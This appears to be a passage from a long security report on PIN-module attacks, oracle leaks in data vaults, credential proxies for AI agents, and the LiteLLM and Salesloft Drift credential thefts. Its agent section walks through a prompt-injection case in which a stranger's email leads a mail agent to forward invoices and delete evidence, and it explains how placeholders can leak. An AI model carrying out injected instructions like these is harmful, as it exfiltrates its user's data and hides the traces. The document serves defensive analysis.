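Another command calculates the offset when a customer chooses a new PIN. Banks did not treat offsets as secret, but an offset is the difference between a PIN and a number that the module keeps hidden. Someone who gets the module to calculate an offset for a PIN they already know can subtract to find the hidden number. The command did not check that the PIN and the account belonged to the same customer. Berkman and Ostrovsky concluded that these supposedly harmless outputs may reveal as much as the PIN itself.

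They estimated that some of the attacks could expose up to 18 million PINs an hour. Bond and Zieliński's figures come to about 14,000 an hour, but most of the difference comes from the assumed hardware speed. The choice of command reduces the number of calls per PIN from 15 to one or two.

The attacks on switches are also beyond the control of the bank that issued the card, because it does not employ the switch's staff or configure its HSM. People in the industry believed that commands needing the issuer's key were harmless on a switch, which doesn't have that key. Berkman and Ostrovsky showed that an attacker could use some of these commands with a different key and still learn the PINs. They advised issuers to turn off the PIN-change commands and the conversion between formats in their own facilities, even if customers could then no longer choose their PINs.

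### Whether thieves used these methods

Both papers assumed an attacker with inside access to the HSM, so the industry largely dismissed the threat. But hackers can get the same access by breaking into the network. In December 2008 IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, warned that intruders at financial and retail companies were targeting HSMs to find PINs by brute force. It told companies to make their HSMs reject commands that take an unencrypted PIN and return an encrypted one.

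A month earlier, hackers broke into the payment processor RBS WorldPay. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Effort Defeats Major Hacking Ring* (2009), they compromised the encryption protecting its payroll cards and raised the limits on the accounts. Accomplices with 44 counterfeit cards then withdrew more than $9 million in under 12 hours, an average of over $200,000 a card. Lawfare reports that the hackers reverse-engineered the PINs from encrypted data. Neither account explains how, so it is unclear whether they used HSM commands. The case does show that a withdrawal limit is weak protection if an intruder can raise it.

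In April 2009, Verizon (2009) announced its annual breach report, which covered 285 million stolen records from 90 confirmed breaches. The announcement described an "explosion" of attacks on PIN data in the previous year and mentioned malware that copies data from a computer's memory, but not HSM commands. Bryan Sartin, who ran Verizon's investigations, said in an interview reported by Zetter (2009), in *PIN Crackers Nab Holy Grail of Bank Card Security*, that a thief "tricks the HSM into providing the encryption key". He blamed poor configuration and surplus functions that manufacturers include to suit customers in many countries. Zetter quotes the report as saying that PIN attacks were a small share of the cases but exposed the most records.

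Verizon's investigators gave more detail in a webinar that July. A blog post, *Verizon Business reveals details of Encryption Key Compromises* (2009), lists two attacks among the main threats. One targets PIN translation and is similar in principle to Berkman and Ostrovsky's. The other sends the HSM millions of commands to work out a PIN.

Others doubted this. Thales, the largest maker of payment HSMs, told Zetter that it knew of no such attacks. Securosis argued that thieves had not cracked any PINs and were copying unencrypted data or keys from the devices' memory. But Sartin, whose team had investigated the cases, said that criminals were using both memory theft and HSM abuse, and described them as separate methods. Securosis also knew of some undisclosed breaches, but it only inferred memory theft at one processor, Heartland, and said the inference would stand until someone disproved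 it. IC3's warning also supports Sartin. Some criminals therefore probably did abuse HSM commands, but Sartin named no victims, and outsiders cannot tell how many PINs were obtained this way.

### What changed, and what a bank still has to switch on

The PCI Security Standards Council told Zetter in April 2009 that it would start testing HSMs the following week, and that the tests would cover their commands ("logical" security) as well as their casing. By 2014, US bank regulators were telling institutions that create PINs to follow the Council's PIN and HSM requirements, in the FFIEC's *Cyber Attacks on Financial Institutions' ATM and Card Authorization Systems*.

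Bond and Zieliński proposed that HSMs accept only authorised decimalisation tables, and IBM now offers this. According to IBM's *Decimalization tables*, a bank can store its approved tables in the module, which then rejects requests that supply any others. The bank has to load the same tables into every module, because the software sends work to whichever one is free. Another setting, described in IBM's *ANSI X9.8 PIN*, stops a caller from changing the account number attached to an encrypted PIN or moving the PIN into a format that has no account number. Berkman and Ostrovsky's attacks relied on those conversions.

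These restrictions are off by default, and a bank needs a special workstation to turn them on, according to IBM's *ANSI X9.8 PIN restrictions*. Banks have reason to be cautious, because turning on the table restriction before loading any tables makes all the affected requests fail, according to IBM's *Use stored decimalization tables only*. But until a bank turns it on, the module accepts altered tables. Thales, by contrast, said in 2009 that its modules arrived secure and that customers weakened them to support old software. A bank therefore has to check its HSM's settings, because it cannot tell from the make whether it is protected.

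### Applying the test to a vault

The operator of any vault can start by listing every command whose result depends on a stored secret, even if the command doesn't return the secret. The operator can then work out how much a caller could learn by repeating each command with different inputs.

A token that hides the six middle digits of a card number, as in the PCI Security Standards Council's sample, leaves 100,000 possible card numbers. If the vault lets a fraud-checking program test whether a token matches a full card number, a thief using that program's login would need about 50,000 attempts on average to find one card number, which takes about a week at five requests a minute.

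If the vault also lets the program search for cards by their opening digits, the thief can find the hidden digits one at a time. Each takes at most nine searches, except the last, which can be worked out from the check digit. The total is at most 45 searches, or nine minutes at the same rate of five a minute. Neither command returns a card number, and each might look harmless in a design review.

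Several other kinds of command belong on the list:

- **Verification.** A service that confirms whether a Social Security number belongs to a named person can be used to guess it. If the caller already has the last four digits, only 100,000 combinations remain.
- **Masked views.** One role may see the first five digits of a Social Security number and another the last four. A thief who controls an account in each role has the whole number.
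- **Creating tokens.** As with Capital One's repeatable tokens, a caller who may only create tokens can sometimes reverse stolen ones.

Once the operator knows which commands leak, the best remedy is usually to give the caller fewer options. For example, the fraud-checking program could keep its exact match but lose the search by opening digits. Where the business needs a leaky command, the vault can limit failed attempts on each record over weeks or months, as well as requests per minute. A correct answer should not automatically reset the count of failed attempts, or the real customer's activity could keep clearing it while a thief continues to guess. Someone could also use this limit to lock a customer's record on purpose by sending wrong guesses, so staff need a way to unlock it.

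An operator can count the requests needed only for attacks that somebody has already thought of. Banks had used IBM's PIN method for about two decades before Bond and Zieliński published their attack on it, and they concluded that a correct specification for such an interface may be as hard to write as correct code. An operator who calculates that a secret takes 50,000 requests to guess should therefore set the request limit well below what that figure seems to allow.

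## Credential proxies for AI agents: use without disclosure

An agent credential proxy, like a bank's PIN module, lets callers use secrets they cannot see. Although the PIN module accepts only a fixed list of commands, clever callers have still extracted PINs from it. An agent can send a proxy almost any web request, and text written by a stranger may have influenced that request.

### One request through Agent Vault

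Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes an agent that works on a company's code and needs to call GitHub. An administrator has given the proxy a GitHub access token and a rule that assigns the token to api.github.com. The agent has only the placeholder `__github_token__`.

1. The agent writes an ordinary request to api.github.com, with the placeholder where the access token would normally go.
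2. A standard setting on the agent's machine, HTTPS_PROXY, sends the request to the proxy instead of to GitHub.
3. The proxy identifies the agent, finds the rule for api.github.com and decrypts the real access token into its memory.
4. It swaps the placeholder for the access token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub receives a normal authenticated call, and its answer returns to the agent through the proxy.

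In the current version of Infisical's Agent Vault, the agent identifies itself with a session token. Whoever opens the session can choose how long it lasts, such as 30 minutes, eight hours or seven days, or set no expiry, which amounts to standing access. Each session opens one "access bundle", a list of services with a credential for each, so the bundle is the agent's scope.

A thief who steals the session token can't use it to fetch the GitHub credential, but can send requests through the proxy until the session ends. The thief must be able to reach the proxy to do this, which is one reason Infisical recommends keeping it on a private network. It also recommends running the proxy on a separate machine from the agent. Two containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let the agent's container read the proxy's credentials.

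HTTPS normally hides a request's contents from any machine along the way, so a proxy that edits requests has to decrypt them first. Anthropic explains that the operator must install the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine so that the agent accepts the proxy. The proxy can then read everything the agent exchanges with the service, including emails and files, which gives an intruder another reason to attack the proxy.

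Some programs ignore the HTTPS_PROXY setting, and Anthropic gives the example of Node.js's fetch function, which does so by default. Such a program sends the placeholder directly to GitHub, which rejects it, so the real credential isn't exposed. But the same program could send the company's files to any website without the transfer appearing in the proxy's log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that authorizes agents' actions, prevents this bypass by putting the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway.

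### Auth0's Token Vault returns the access token

Auth0 runs login systems for other companies' software. Its Token Vault is for applications whose agents act for many users, for example by managing each user's Google calendar. Each user approves the connection once, and Auth0 stores the access token that Google issues. When the agent needs the calendar, the application gets that user's token from Token Vault and calls Google itself. The application therefore has the right to reveal the token, whereas an agent behind Agent Vault has only the right to use a credential.

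Token Vault controls whose access token the application gets. Auth0's *Handling Third-Party Access Tokens Securely in AI Agents* describes a simpler design, where the application sends a user's ID and the name of a service and gets back the matching access token. If a bug or a trick puts the wrong ID in the request, the application receives another user's token. An intruder in the application could go through the IDs one by one and collect every user's token. 700Credit's lookup service had much the same fault.

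Auth0's software sends Token Vault a credential from the user's current session, such as a refresh token, and Token Vault identifies the user from that. The request has no field for a user ID, so an agent working for one user can't get another user's access token just by naming them.

An intruder who controls the application's server could presumably still collect session credentials as users arrive and exchange each one for that user's access tokens. The number of users at risk would depend on how many session credentials the server keeps and for how long.

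The developer also has to keep the returned access token away from the language model. In separate guidance, Auth0 warns that any credential in the model's context window (the text the model is working from) is exposed, because a malicious web page or file can get the model to repeat it. With Agent Vault, the developer has no real credential to protect from the model. A service could combine the two approaches. A proxy would use the session credential to pick the right user's access token, then attach the token to the request without returning it to the application.

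### A proxy beside each agent

A proxy that serves many agents holds all their credentials. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) proposes giving each agent its own proxy. Maiti, an executive at Commure and the founder of nFactor Technologies, describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 API keys in one agent's startup file, and credential files that any program on the machine could read.

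In Maiti's design, each agent runs beside a "sidecar", a small proxy in a neighbouring container. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request. The sidecar also limits how often the agent can send requests, how large they can be and where they can go.

Suppose each of the nine agents uses four keys that no other agent needs. An intruder who takes over a shared proxy gets 36 keys, while one who takes over a sidecar gets four. The sidecar's advantage shrinks if the agents share keys, because a key that all nine use is stored in nine places, and an intruder needs to break into only one. Maiti writes that the sidecar holds "all credentials" and doesn't say whether that means only the ones its own agent needs. If every sidecar held every agent's keys, the design would be worse than a single well-guarded proxy.

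Some concentration remains even with separate sidecars. They get their keys from the secret store of Kubernetes, the software that runs the containers, so an administrator with full access to that store can reach every key. The company also built an AI agent to audit the others and gave it remote access to all nine machines, and Maiti calls it the highest-value target in the fleet.

The paper initially presents the architecture as deployed, but later lists the sidecars as part of a "migration target". The most recent machines it describes still kept credentials in files, with tighter permissions. Its practical results, such as fixing four serious findings on the day they were discovered, came from cleaning up those files, so they don't show whether sidecars work.

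### Sixteen probes at Corvic

The best direct test of hidden credentials comes from *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), which examined Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes and sells the vault, and they ran the test in their own account. The vault works much like Agent Vault, except that the agent's code receives the name of a "connector" instead of a placeholder.

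On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside Corvic's sandbox, the restricted environment where agents' code runs. The code had a connector for GitHub in one experiment and a connector for FRED, an economic data service, in the other. They made 16 probes in total and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand.

The code found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in a request it had prepared for GitHub. It then called three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none had received a credential. OpenAI's API, for which the code had no connector, returned a missing-authentication error. The code's requests to the cloud provider's internal service for issuing credentials timed out.

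A vault that never attached a credential would pass all of those tests, so the researchers also checked that a credential was in use. The code called GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub responded as it would to a logged-in user. All 16 probes had the expected security result.

The call to FRED failed because FRED requires the key in the web address, but Corvic's connector was set up to send it in a header. No key leaked, but the experiment never showed a credential working. The evidence that the vault attaches credentials in the right place and nowhere else therefore comes mostly from GitHub.

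Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test redirects, in which one address sends a caller on to another, or what happens when an attacker controls an approved destination. They also did not verify the separation between customers, the completeness of the audit log or the controls on administrators. For a vault that pools many customers' credentials, these may matter more than whether one agent can find a key in its own sandbox. The researchers did not try to mislead an agent with prompt injection either, and they call such a test the most valuable next step.

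### When the destination repeats the credential

The three websites in Corvic's test that repeated requests back were not approved destinations, so the vault was not supposed to send them a credential. An approved destination does receive the real credential, and if its response repeats the request, the agent can read the credential there. BoxLite, which provides sandboxes for agents, tells customers to use only a fake token when they test its proxy with an echo service, because the response contains whatever the service received. An ordinary service might also repeat the credential in an error message or on a debugging page.

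A misled agent can also leak a credential through an approved service. In an example from Varlock's *Proxy routing rules*, the agent asks an approved mail service to send an email with the placeholder in its body. If the proxy replaces placeholders anywhere in a request, it puts the real key into the email, and the mail service delivers it. Varlock therefore replaces placeholders only in headers unless an administrator allows it elsewhere. Earendil Works also defaults to headers and never replaces placeholders in request bodies.

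Infisical describes Agent Vault as swapping the placeholder wherever it appears in the request, which would seem to include an email's body. An earlier Infisical product, Agent Proxy, was stricter. According to Infisical's *Proxied Services*, an administrator lists the parts of a request where the swap may happen. Allowing it only in headers would not work for every service. Telegram, for example, expects a bot's key in the web address.

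Some proxies also filter responses. Novita AI looks for the real credential in a response and tries to replace it with the placeholder before the agent sees the response, though only in supported formats. Another tool's documentation on cljdoc describes the same check on response bodies and headers.

A filter can miss a credential that comes back in a different form. Many services accept a header containing a username and password joined together and encoded in Base64, which anyone can reverse. If the service repeats that header in its response, a filter that searches only for the plain password will miss it. Filtering is therefore best used as a backup to sending each credential only to the hosts that need it.

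### TRM Labs adds a missing connection

TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, wanted to use Agent Vault for its internal agents but kept its secrets in HashiCorp Vault, which Agent Vault could not read. In *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (2026), the engineer Preet Bhinder describes adding the missing connection to a copy of Agent Vault's open-source code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, and other AI agents reviewed it after being told to assume it was wrong.

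The reviewers found that a new database migration had the same number as an existing one, which would have stopped the broker from starting. They also found that the broker didn't check its own HashiCorp Vault login credential at startup, so a bad one would have failed silently later. Neither fault would have leaked a secret, but either could have cut off all the agents at once, because every agent's requests go through the broker.

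TRM Labs has two systems that can reveal the same secret, and has to control who may do so in both. After each significant change, Bhinder ran a demonstration that revealed a secret in HashiCorp Vault, then revealed the same secret after Agent Vault had synchronized it. This seems to contradict Bhinder's claim that with a broker, secrets "stay exactly where they already live".

Bhinder concludes that if someone compromises an agent, "a placeholder is all an attacker gets". That is true if the attacker only wants to copy the credential. An attacker who can direct the agent can also make any request that the proxy will carry out for the agent.

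### Sending mail without the mailbox password

Suppose a sales manager has an agent that reads incoming mail, answers routine questions and deletes junk. A proxy holds the mailbox credential, which allows reading, sending and deleting. A stranger sends the manager an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward every invoice to an outside address, then delete the forwarded copies and the stranger's message.

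If the model follows these instructions, it writes a series of ordinary requests to the mail service, each containing the placeholder. The proxy recognizes the agent, finds the mail service in its rules and attaches the real credential. The mail service then sends the invoices and deletes the evidence. The proxy has worked as designed, and the stranger has obtained the invoices without ever seeing the credential.

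In a confused deputy attack, a party without permission gets a more privileged one to act on its behalf, as Hartman describes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. Credential proxies are open to this problem. According to Vercel's *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, they stop code from copying a secret out but do not prevent misuse while the system is running. Payment-capable card tokens can likewise be misused even if the card number is never disclosed.

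Hiding the credential still helps, because without a copy of it the stranger has to keep misleading the agent and can act only while the agent's session lasts. But a revocation can take a minute to reach the proxy, and in that time an agent deleting five messages a second could delete another 300.

The proxy's log may not show misuse. Infisical says it records details including the method, host, path, status, matched service and outcome of each request. Forwarding an invoice to a stranger can look the same in those fields as answering a customer, because the recipient's address is normally in the request body.

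Kenney and colleagues reached a similar view of their own product. They scored eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The scores fell less for prompt injection through outside content (25 to 12) and for a connector with too many privileges (20 to 15). These scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but their order makes sense because the vault keeps the credential out of the agent's reach without changing the credential's permissions.

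### Narrowing what the agent may do

An operator can start by restricting where the agent's requests go. Agent Vault has a setting that blocks requests to any host outside the agent's access bundle. According to Infisical's *Security & Architecture*, Agent Vault's predecessor forwarded requests to unlisted hosts by default, without credentials, because agents often need to read documentation or install software. Blocking unlisted hosts would stop the sales agent from uploading invoices to a stranger's website.

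It would not stop the agent from emailing them, because the mail service has to be on the list and will deliver to any address. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain the proxy allows. The healthcare design has the same gap because it lets one group of agents reach Slack and Telegram, and both can carry a message to an outsider.

The next step is to restrict what the agent can do at each destination. Agent Vault can limit a service to certain HTTP methods, which distinguish reading from changing or deleting, and to addresses that begin with a certain path. If the sales agent may only read, it can't forward or delete the invoices, but it can't answer customers either. Once the operator allows it to send mail, a rule of this kind can't permit mail to customers while blocking mail to strangers.

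To limit what an agent does with a credential, the proxy has to check the contents of the request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent a narrow, non-transferable permission to perform an action, and accepting only web requests that fit a fixed format. An operator could use such a format to allow only replies to people who had already written in. The researchers built a prototype and described how they would evaluate it.

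Proxy rules can also contain mistakes. According to Varlock, its rules are case-sensitive, while some services ignore case, so a rule that blocks "/send" would let "/Send" through. It is safer to list the allowed actions and refuse the rest. If the service offers a read-only credential, the operator should use one for any agent that only reads, because the limit then holds even if a proxy rule is wrong.

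Binding the agent to one user or task limits how far an attack can spread. The sales agent should be able to reach the manager's mailbox and no one else's. Infisical warns that when agents with different jobs share an identity, each gets the combined access of all of them. If the sales agent shared an identity with a billing agent, the stranger's email could lead to refunds as well as stolen invoices. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that gives each agent a short-lived grant, limited to that agent's part of the task and tied to its identity. A hijacked agent could then use only its own grant, so the attacker could still reach the manager's mailbox but not the others.

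The operator also has to control who writes the rules, because whoever chooses the destination can have the credential sent to themselves. Infisical addressed this in Agent Proxy by requiring anyone who set up or changed a service to have permission to read every secret it used.

Human approval can catch harmful requests that the rules allow. Onyx describes a proxy that lets routine reads through but pauses actions such as sending an email, attaching the real credential only after a person approves. The sales manager would have a chance to notice the strange address before the invoices were sent. But a manager who had to approve 200 ordinary replies a day would soon stop reading them.

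*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes limited mandates that a person signs, approval for individual actions, and records that link each action to the person who authorized it. The manager could sign a mandate for replies to existing customers and approve new recipients and deletions one at a time. The approval screen should show the recipient and attachments from the request itself, because a misled agent could write a misleading summary.

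## LiteLLM and Salesloft Drift: thefts of pooled credentials

A proxy can keep a key away from an AI agent, but someone still has to store the key. In August 2025 thieves stole access and refresh tokens that Drift, an AI chat service, held for many customers, and used them to copy sales records belonging to hundreds of those customers. In March 2026 a criminal group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to many AI providers. These versions searched the machines that ran them for passwords and keys, so users lost secrets from their own computers, not from a central LiteLLM vault.

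### How thieves came to publish LiteLLM

A company that runs LiteLLM as a shared gateway gives it keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. Programmers also install LiteLLM as a component of other software. They sometimes do so without knowing it, because agent frameworks and similar tools download it automatically. LiteLLM is available from PyPI, the public site that distributes Python packages.

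The thieves, a group called TeamPCP, got in through Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's build system used to check for vulnerabilities. On 19 March they slipped credential-stealing code into Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in the build system they oversaw. All the build steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the system didn't fix which version of Trivy it used, so it picked up the malicious one. As a result, a scanner that didn't need to publish anything could read the token for publishing LiteLLM.

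This account is probably right. The Python community's advisory on OSV, *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), also describes a token exposed through Trivy and then a malicious upload. However, CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) notes that nobody has released the record of the build job, the identity of the stolen token or the PyPI login that would connect the two.

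### What the two versions took

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). In the first version, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. The second added a file called litellm_init.pth, which Python processes every time it starts, so any Python program on the machine could set off the theft, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

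According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for environment variables (settings that programs read when they run), SSH keys for logging in to servers, cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that the targets included variables holding OpenAI and Anthropic keys. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked like the project's own but belonged to the thieves.

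The losses therefore depended on what else was on the machine. A developer who ran no gateway could still lose the cloud keys on a laptop if another tool had installed LiteLLM in the background. The research firm FutureSearch received version 1.82.8 that way, through an add-on running in the code editor Cursor.

Many of the gateways that pooled keys probably escaped the attack. LiteLLM says it did not affect the company's hosted service or anyone running its official Docker image, the ready-made package for setting up a gateway. The image specifies exact versions of its components, so it did not download the malicious ones. Companies that built their own image during those hours without specifying exact versions could have downloaded the malicious ones.

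The LiteLLM attack succeeded because a build system exposed a publishing token and many users automatically installed the next release. Hartman writes in the SANS article on confused deputies that it succeeded because LiteLLM concentrated long-lived credentials in one place, but the facts don't support this. Concentration could still make the damage worse, because a company that had installed its gateway from PyPI and kept its provider keys in environment variables could lose all of them at once.

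A bug in the 1.82.8 file exposed the theft. The file started a second copy of Python, which processed the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Trend Micro describes engineers tracing crashed production systems back to the package. Without the bug, the theft would probably have lasted longer.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and most later accounts repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the time as 2 hours 32 minutes. The first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI imposed the quarantine 1 hour 12 minutes later.

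PyPI's figure is more trustworthy because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine itself. By its timings, LiteLLM's 40 minutes ended before anyone had reported the malware. A company that searches its records for only those 40 minutes could miss most of the downloads. LiteLLM's advice to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC as suspect avoids this problem.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. InfoQ's earlier report, *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), put the number at more than 40,000. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day.

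PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. It recommends that users specify the exact versions they install, or set their software to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Either measure would have kept these two versions out. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception.

### The 300 GB and the 500,000 "corporate identities"

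Writers often say the attack yielded 300 GB of data and affected 500,000 corporate identities. The earliest source named for these figures is vx-underground, a group that collects malware samples. Unit 42 credits the group with an estimate of more than 300 GB taken from 500,000 machines, but that estimate covers TeamPCP's whole campaign, not just LiteLLM. Elsewhere in the same report, Unit 42 gives the figure as 500,000 credentials instead of machines.

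BleepingComputer's own sources gave a similar number, but they were counting "data exfils" (separate transfers of stolen data) and said many were duplicates. BleepingComputer could not confirm the number.

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) uses the phrase "corporate identities". The paper proposes separating the component that approves an agent's request from the one that holds the credentials. It gives no source for the number, and it is unclear who first described the number this way. One company can account for thousands of transfers from automated builds, and these transfers are not identities.

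Better evidence became available in August 2026, when researchers obtained some of the stolen files. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files. The archive is about half the reported 300 GB, and its file count is close enough to 500,000 to suggest that the original figure also counted files or transfers. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of the captures to 2,488 company domains. CloudSEK published a similar list of more than 2,500 organizations and told The Hacker News (2026) that its total of about 434,000 counted captured files and events, not victims.

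InfoStealers attributes the archive to the LiteLLM package, but the dates show that most of it came from the earlier attack on Trivy. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organizations and found that the thieves had collected data from 2,085 of them (95 percent) before 24 March. The first record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the thieves published their malicious version of Trivy.

That leaves 103 organizations whose data first appears on the day of the LiteLLM attack. The true number of LiteLLM victims could be much higher. The code in LiteLLM sent its data to a different address from the code in Trivy, so the archive may contain little of the data stolen through LiteLLM.

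A company's presence in the archive doesn't prove that it lost a working credential either. SOCRadar's table lists 2,242 build runs but no secrets for Volkswagen, and 5,642 runs but only 180 secrets for the telecoms company Orange. But The Hacker News reports that Mercor, an AI recruiting company, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorized activity.

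### Drift and the keys to other companies' Salesforce data

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies that used Drift connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Once a company had approved the connection, Salesforce issued Drift an access token and a refresh token, which Drift could use to get a new access token when the old one expired. Drift therefore had ongoing access to the Salesforce data of every company that had connected it.

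Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the theft for Google's threat intelligence group in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, the thieves used Drift's tokens to query one company's Salesforce data after another. Larsen and colleagues do not explain how the thieves got the tokens from Drift. They found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which accepted the tokens because they were valid.

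The published queries show how the thieves worked:

1. They counted the records in four tables: accounts, possible sales, users and support cases.
2. They listed 20 active users, starting with those who had logged in most recently.
3. They copied support cases, up to 10,000 in one query.
4. They searched the copied data for passwords, for keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), and for access tokens to Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data.

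Google concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. Support cases are a sensible place to look for them, because people sometimes paste passwords or keys into requests for help.

Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". The usual figure of 700 comes from this statement, though it is often repeated without the word "potentially". The figure does not measure how many of those organizations had a usable password in their support cases.

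Salesloft initially indicated that the theft had not affected customers without a Salesforce connection. On 28 August, however, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The damage there was limited because each token opened only an account that someone had connected to Drift, not the other mailboxes at the same company. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

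### One stolen credential leads to another

A thief can use a stolen card number to spend money until the bank cancels the card, but can use a stolen credential to look for more credentials. At Drift, one token could open a company's Salesforce data, where a support case could contain an AWS key that could open the company's files or servers.

TeamPCP's campaign spread in the same way. The group used a token stolen through Trivy to reach LiteLLM and its users. According to Unit 42, it used other publishing tokens from the Trivy theft to infect 47 packages on npm, JavaScript's equivalent of PyPI, in under 60 seconds. CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had also led to the compromise of a European Commission AWS account, from which the thieves took about 91.7 GB of compressed data.

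The exposure formula for card vaults therefore gives only the first part of the loss. Suppose an operator limited each caller to revealing five credentials a minute. A thief could still collect 700 tokens in 140 minutes. If each token gave access to 10,000 support cases, the thief could then copy 7 million cases. The operator's limit would not slow the copying, because the requests would go directly to Salesforce.

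If the chat application had held only the right to use the tokens, every query would have had to go through a proxy, and the operator's limit would still have applied. We can't tell whether this would have stopped the theft, because we don't know how the thieves got the tokens out of Drift. They might have copied them from the proxy's own store.

### The evidence is in someone else's logs

When a thief detokenizes card numbers through a vault, the vault's log can show each request. Drift's logs could at best have shown someone copying OAuth tokens. The thieves used those tokens to query Salesforce, so the evidence of what they took was in Salesforce's records for each affected company.

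The thieves deleted the query jobs they had run, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues told customers to examine the activity of the account that Drift used to connect, and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries. Because the thieves used the same account as Drift, customers needed other details to tell the two apart. Some of the thieves' requests came from software that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", and many came through Tor, a network that hides a user's address.

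A company that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would have refused the requests sent through Tor. This restriction, like the address lists for Basis Theory's management keys, fails once a thief can send requests from an allowed machine.

Salesforce's logs also could not record the final step, because the thieves copied the support cases before searching them for passwords. A customer had to repeat that search on its own data to learn which credentials it had lost. Google suggested searching for terms such as "password", "secret" and "AKIA", which begins the identifier of a long-term AWS key.

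The LiteLLM victims had less evidence to examine, because the code read secrets from memory and files without requesting them from a vault. Many may not know they are victims. Hudson Rock linked fewer than a third of the files in its archive to a company, and InfoStealers reports that many of the rest contain active passwords and keys but nothing that identifies their owner.

### Revoking what the thieves already have

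The service that issued a stolen token has to stop accepting it, because the thieves had their own copies and deleting the tokens from Drift's database would not have stopped them. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Both kinds had to be revoked because a thief with a working refresh token can request another access token. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store and later disabled all its connections with Salesloft's products, according to Field Effect.

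Those steps covered hundreds of companies at once because one issuer, Salesforce, had granted all the tokens to one application. They did not affect the tokens Google had issued for Drift's email connection. Google announced on 28 August that it had revoked those tokens and disabled the connection, so they may have kept working for up to eight days longer. Salesforce's action also did not affect any AWS keys or passwords the thieves had found in support cases, so each customer had to find and cancel those separately.

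Many organizations in SOCRadar's records exposed several kinds of credential, and each kind requires a different action, so TeamPCP's victims had no single issuer to contact.

| Stolen credential | Organizations exposing it | Where someone has to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Private keys | 481 | On every server or service that trusts the matching public key |
| AWS access keys | 321 | In the AWS account |
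| GitLab tokens | 309 | On GitLab, or on the company's own GitLab server |
| OpenAI API keys | 157 | At OpenAI |
| Slack webhooks (addresses for posting messages) | 131 | In Slack |

The order in which stolen credentials are revoked and replaced also matters. On 27 February, an intruder stole credentials from the build system of Aqua Security's Trivy. On 1 March, Aqua revoked the ones it knew about and began issuing replacements. But it did not revoke all the old credentials at once, so at least one still worked while the new ones were going out, and the intruder may have been able to read the new ones too. CloudSEK estimates that one token remained usable for about 20 days. TeamPCP used the remaining access to attack Trivy on 19 March and reached LiteLLM five days later.

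An operator whose credential store has been breached should therefore shut the intruder out first, then cancel every old credential, and then store new ones. Replacing credentials a few at a time is reasonable for routine maintenance, but during a break-in it can give the intruder the new credentials. Operators may still be strongly tempted to do it, because cancelling every credential at once interrupts service for everybody.

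A proxy might hold credentials for 500 users, each with four services. If the users connected those services by approving access, as Drift's customers did, the operator may need to contact only four issuers to revoke all 2,000 tokens. The users then have to approve each connection again. If the users instead pasted in their own API keys, the operator probably can't cancel them and has to ask all 500 people to do it. If a tenth of them ignore the message, 200 keys still work. An operator can prepare for this by recording who issued each credential and who can revoke it, and by storing that list outside the proxy.

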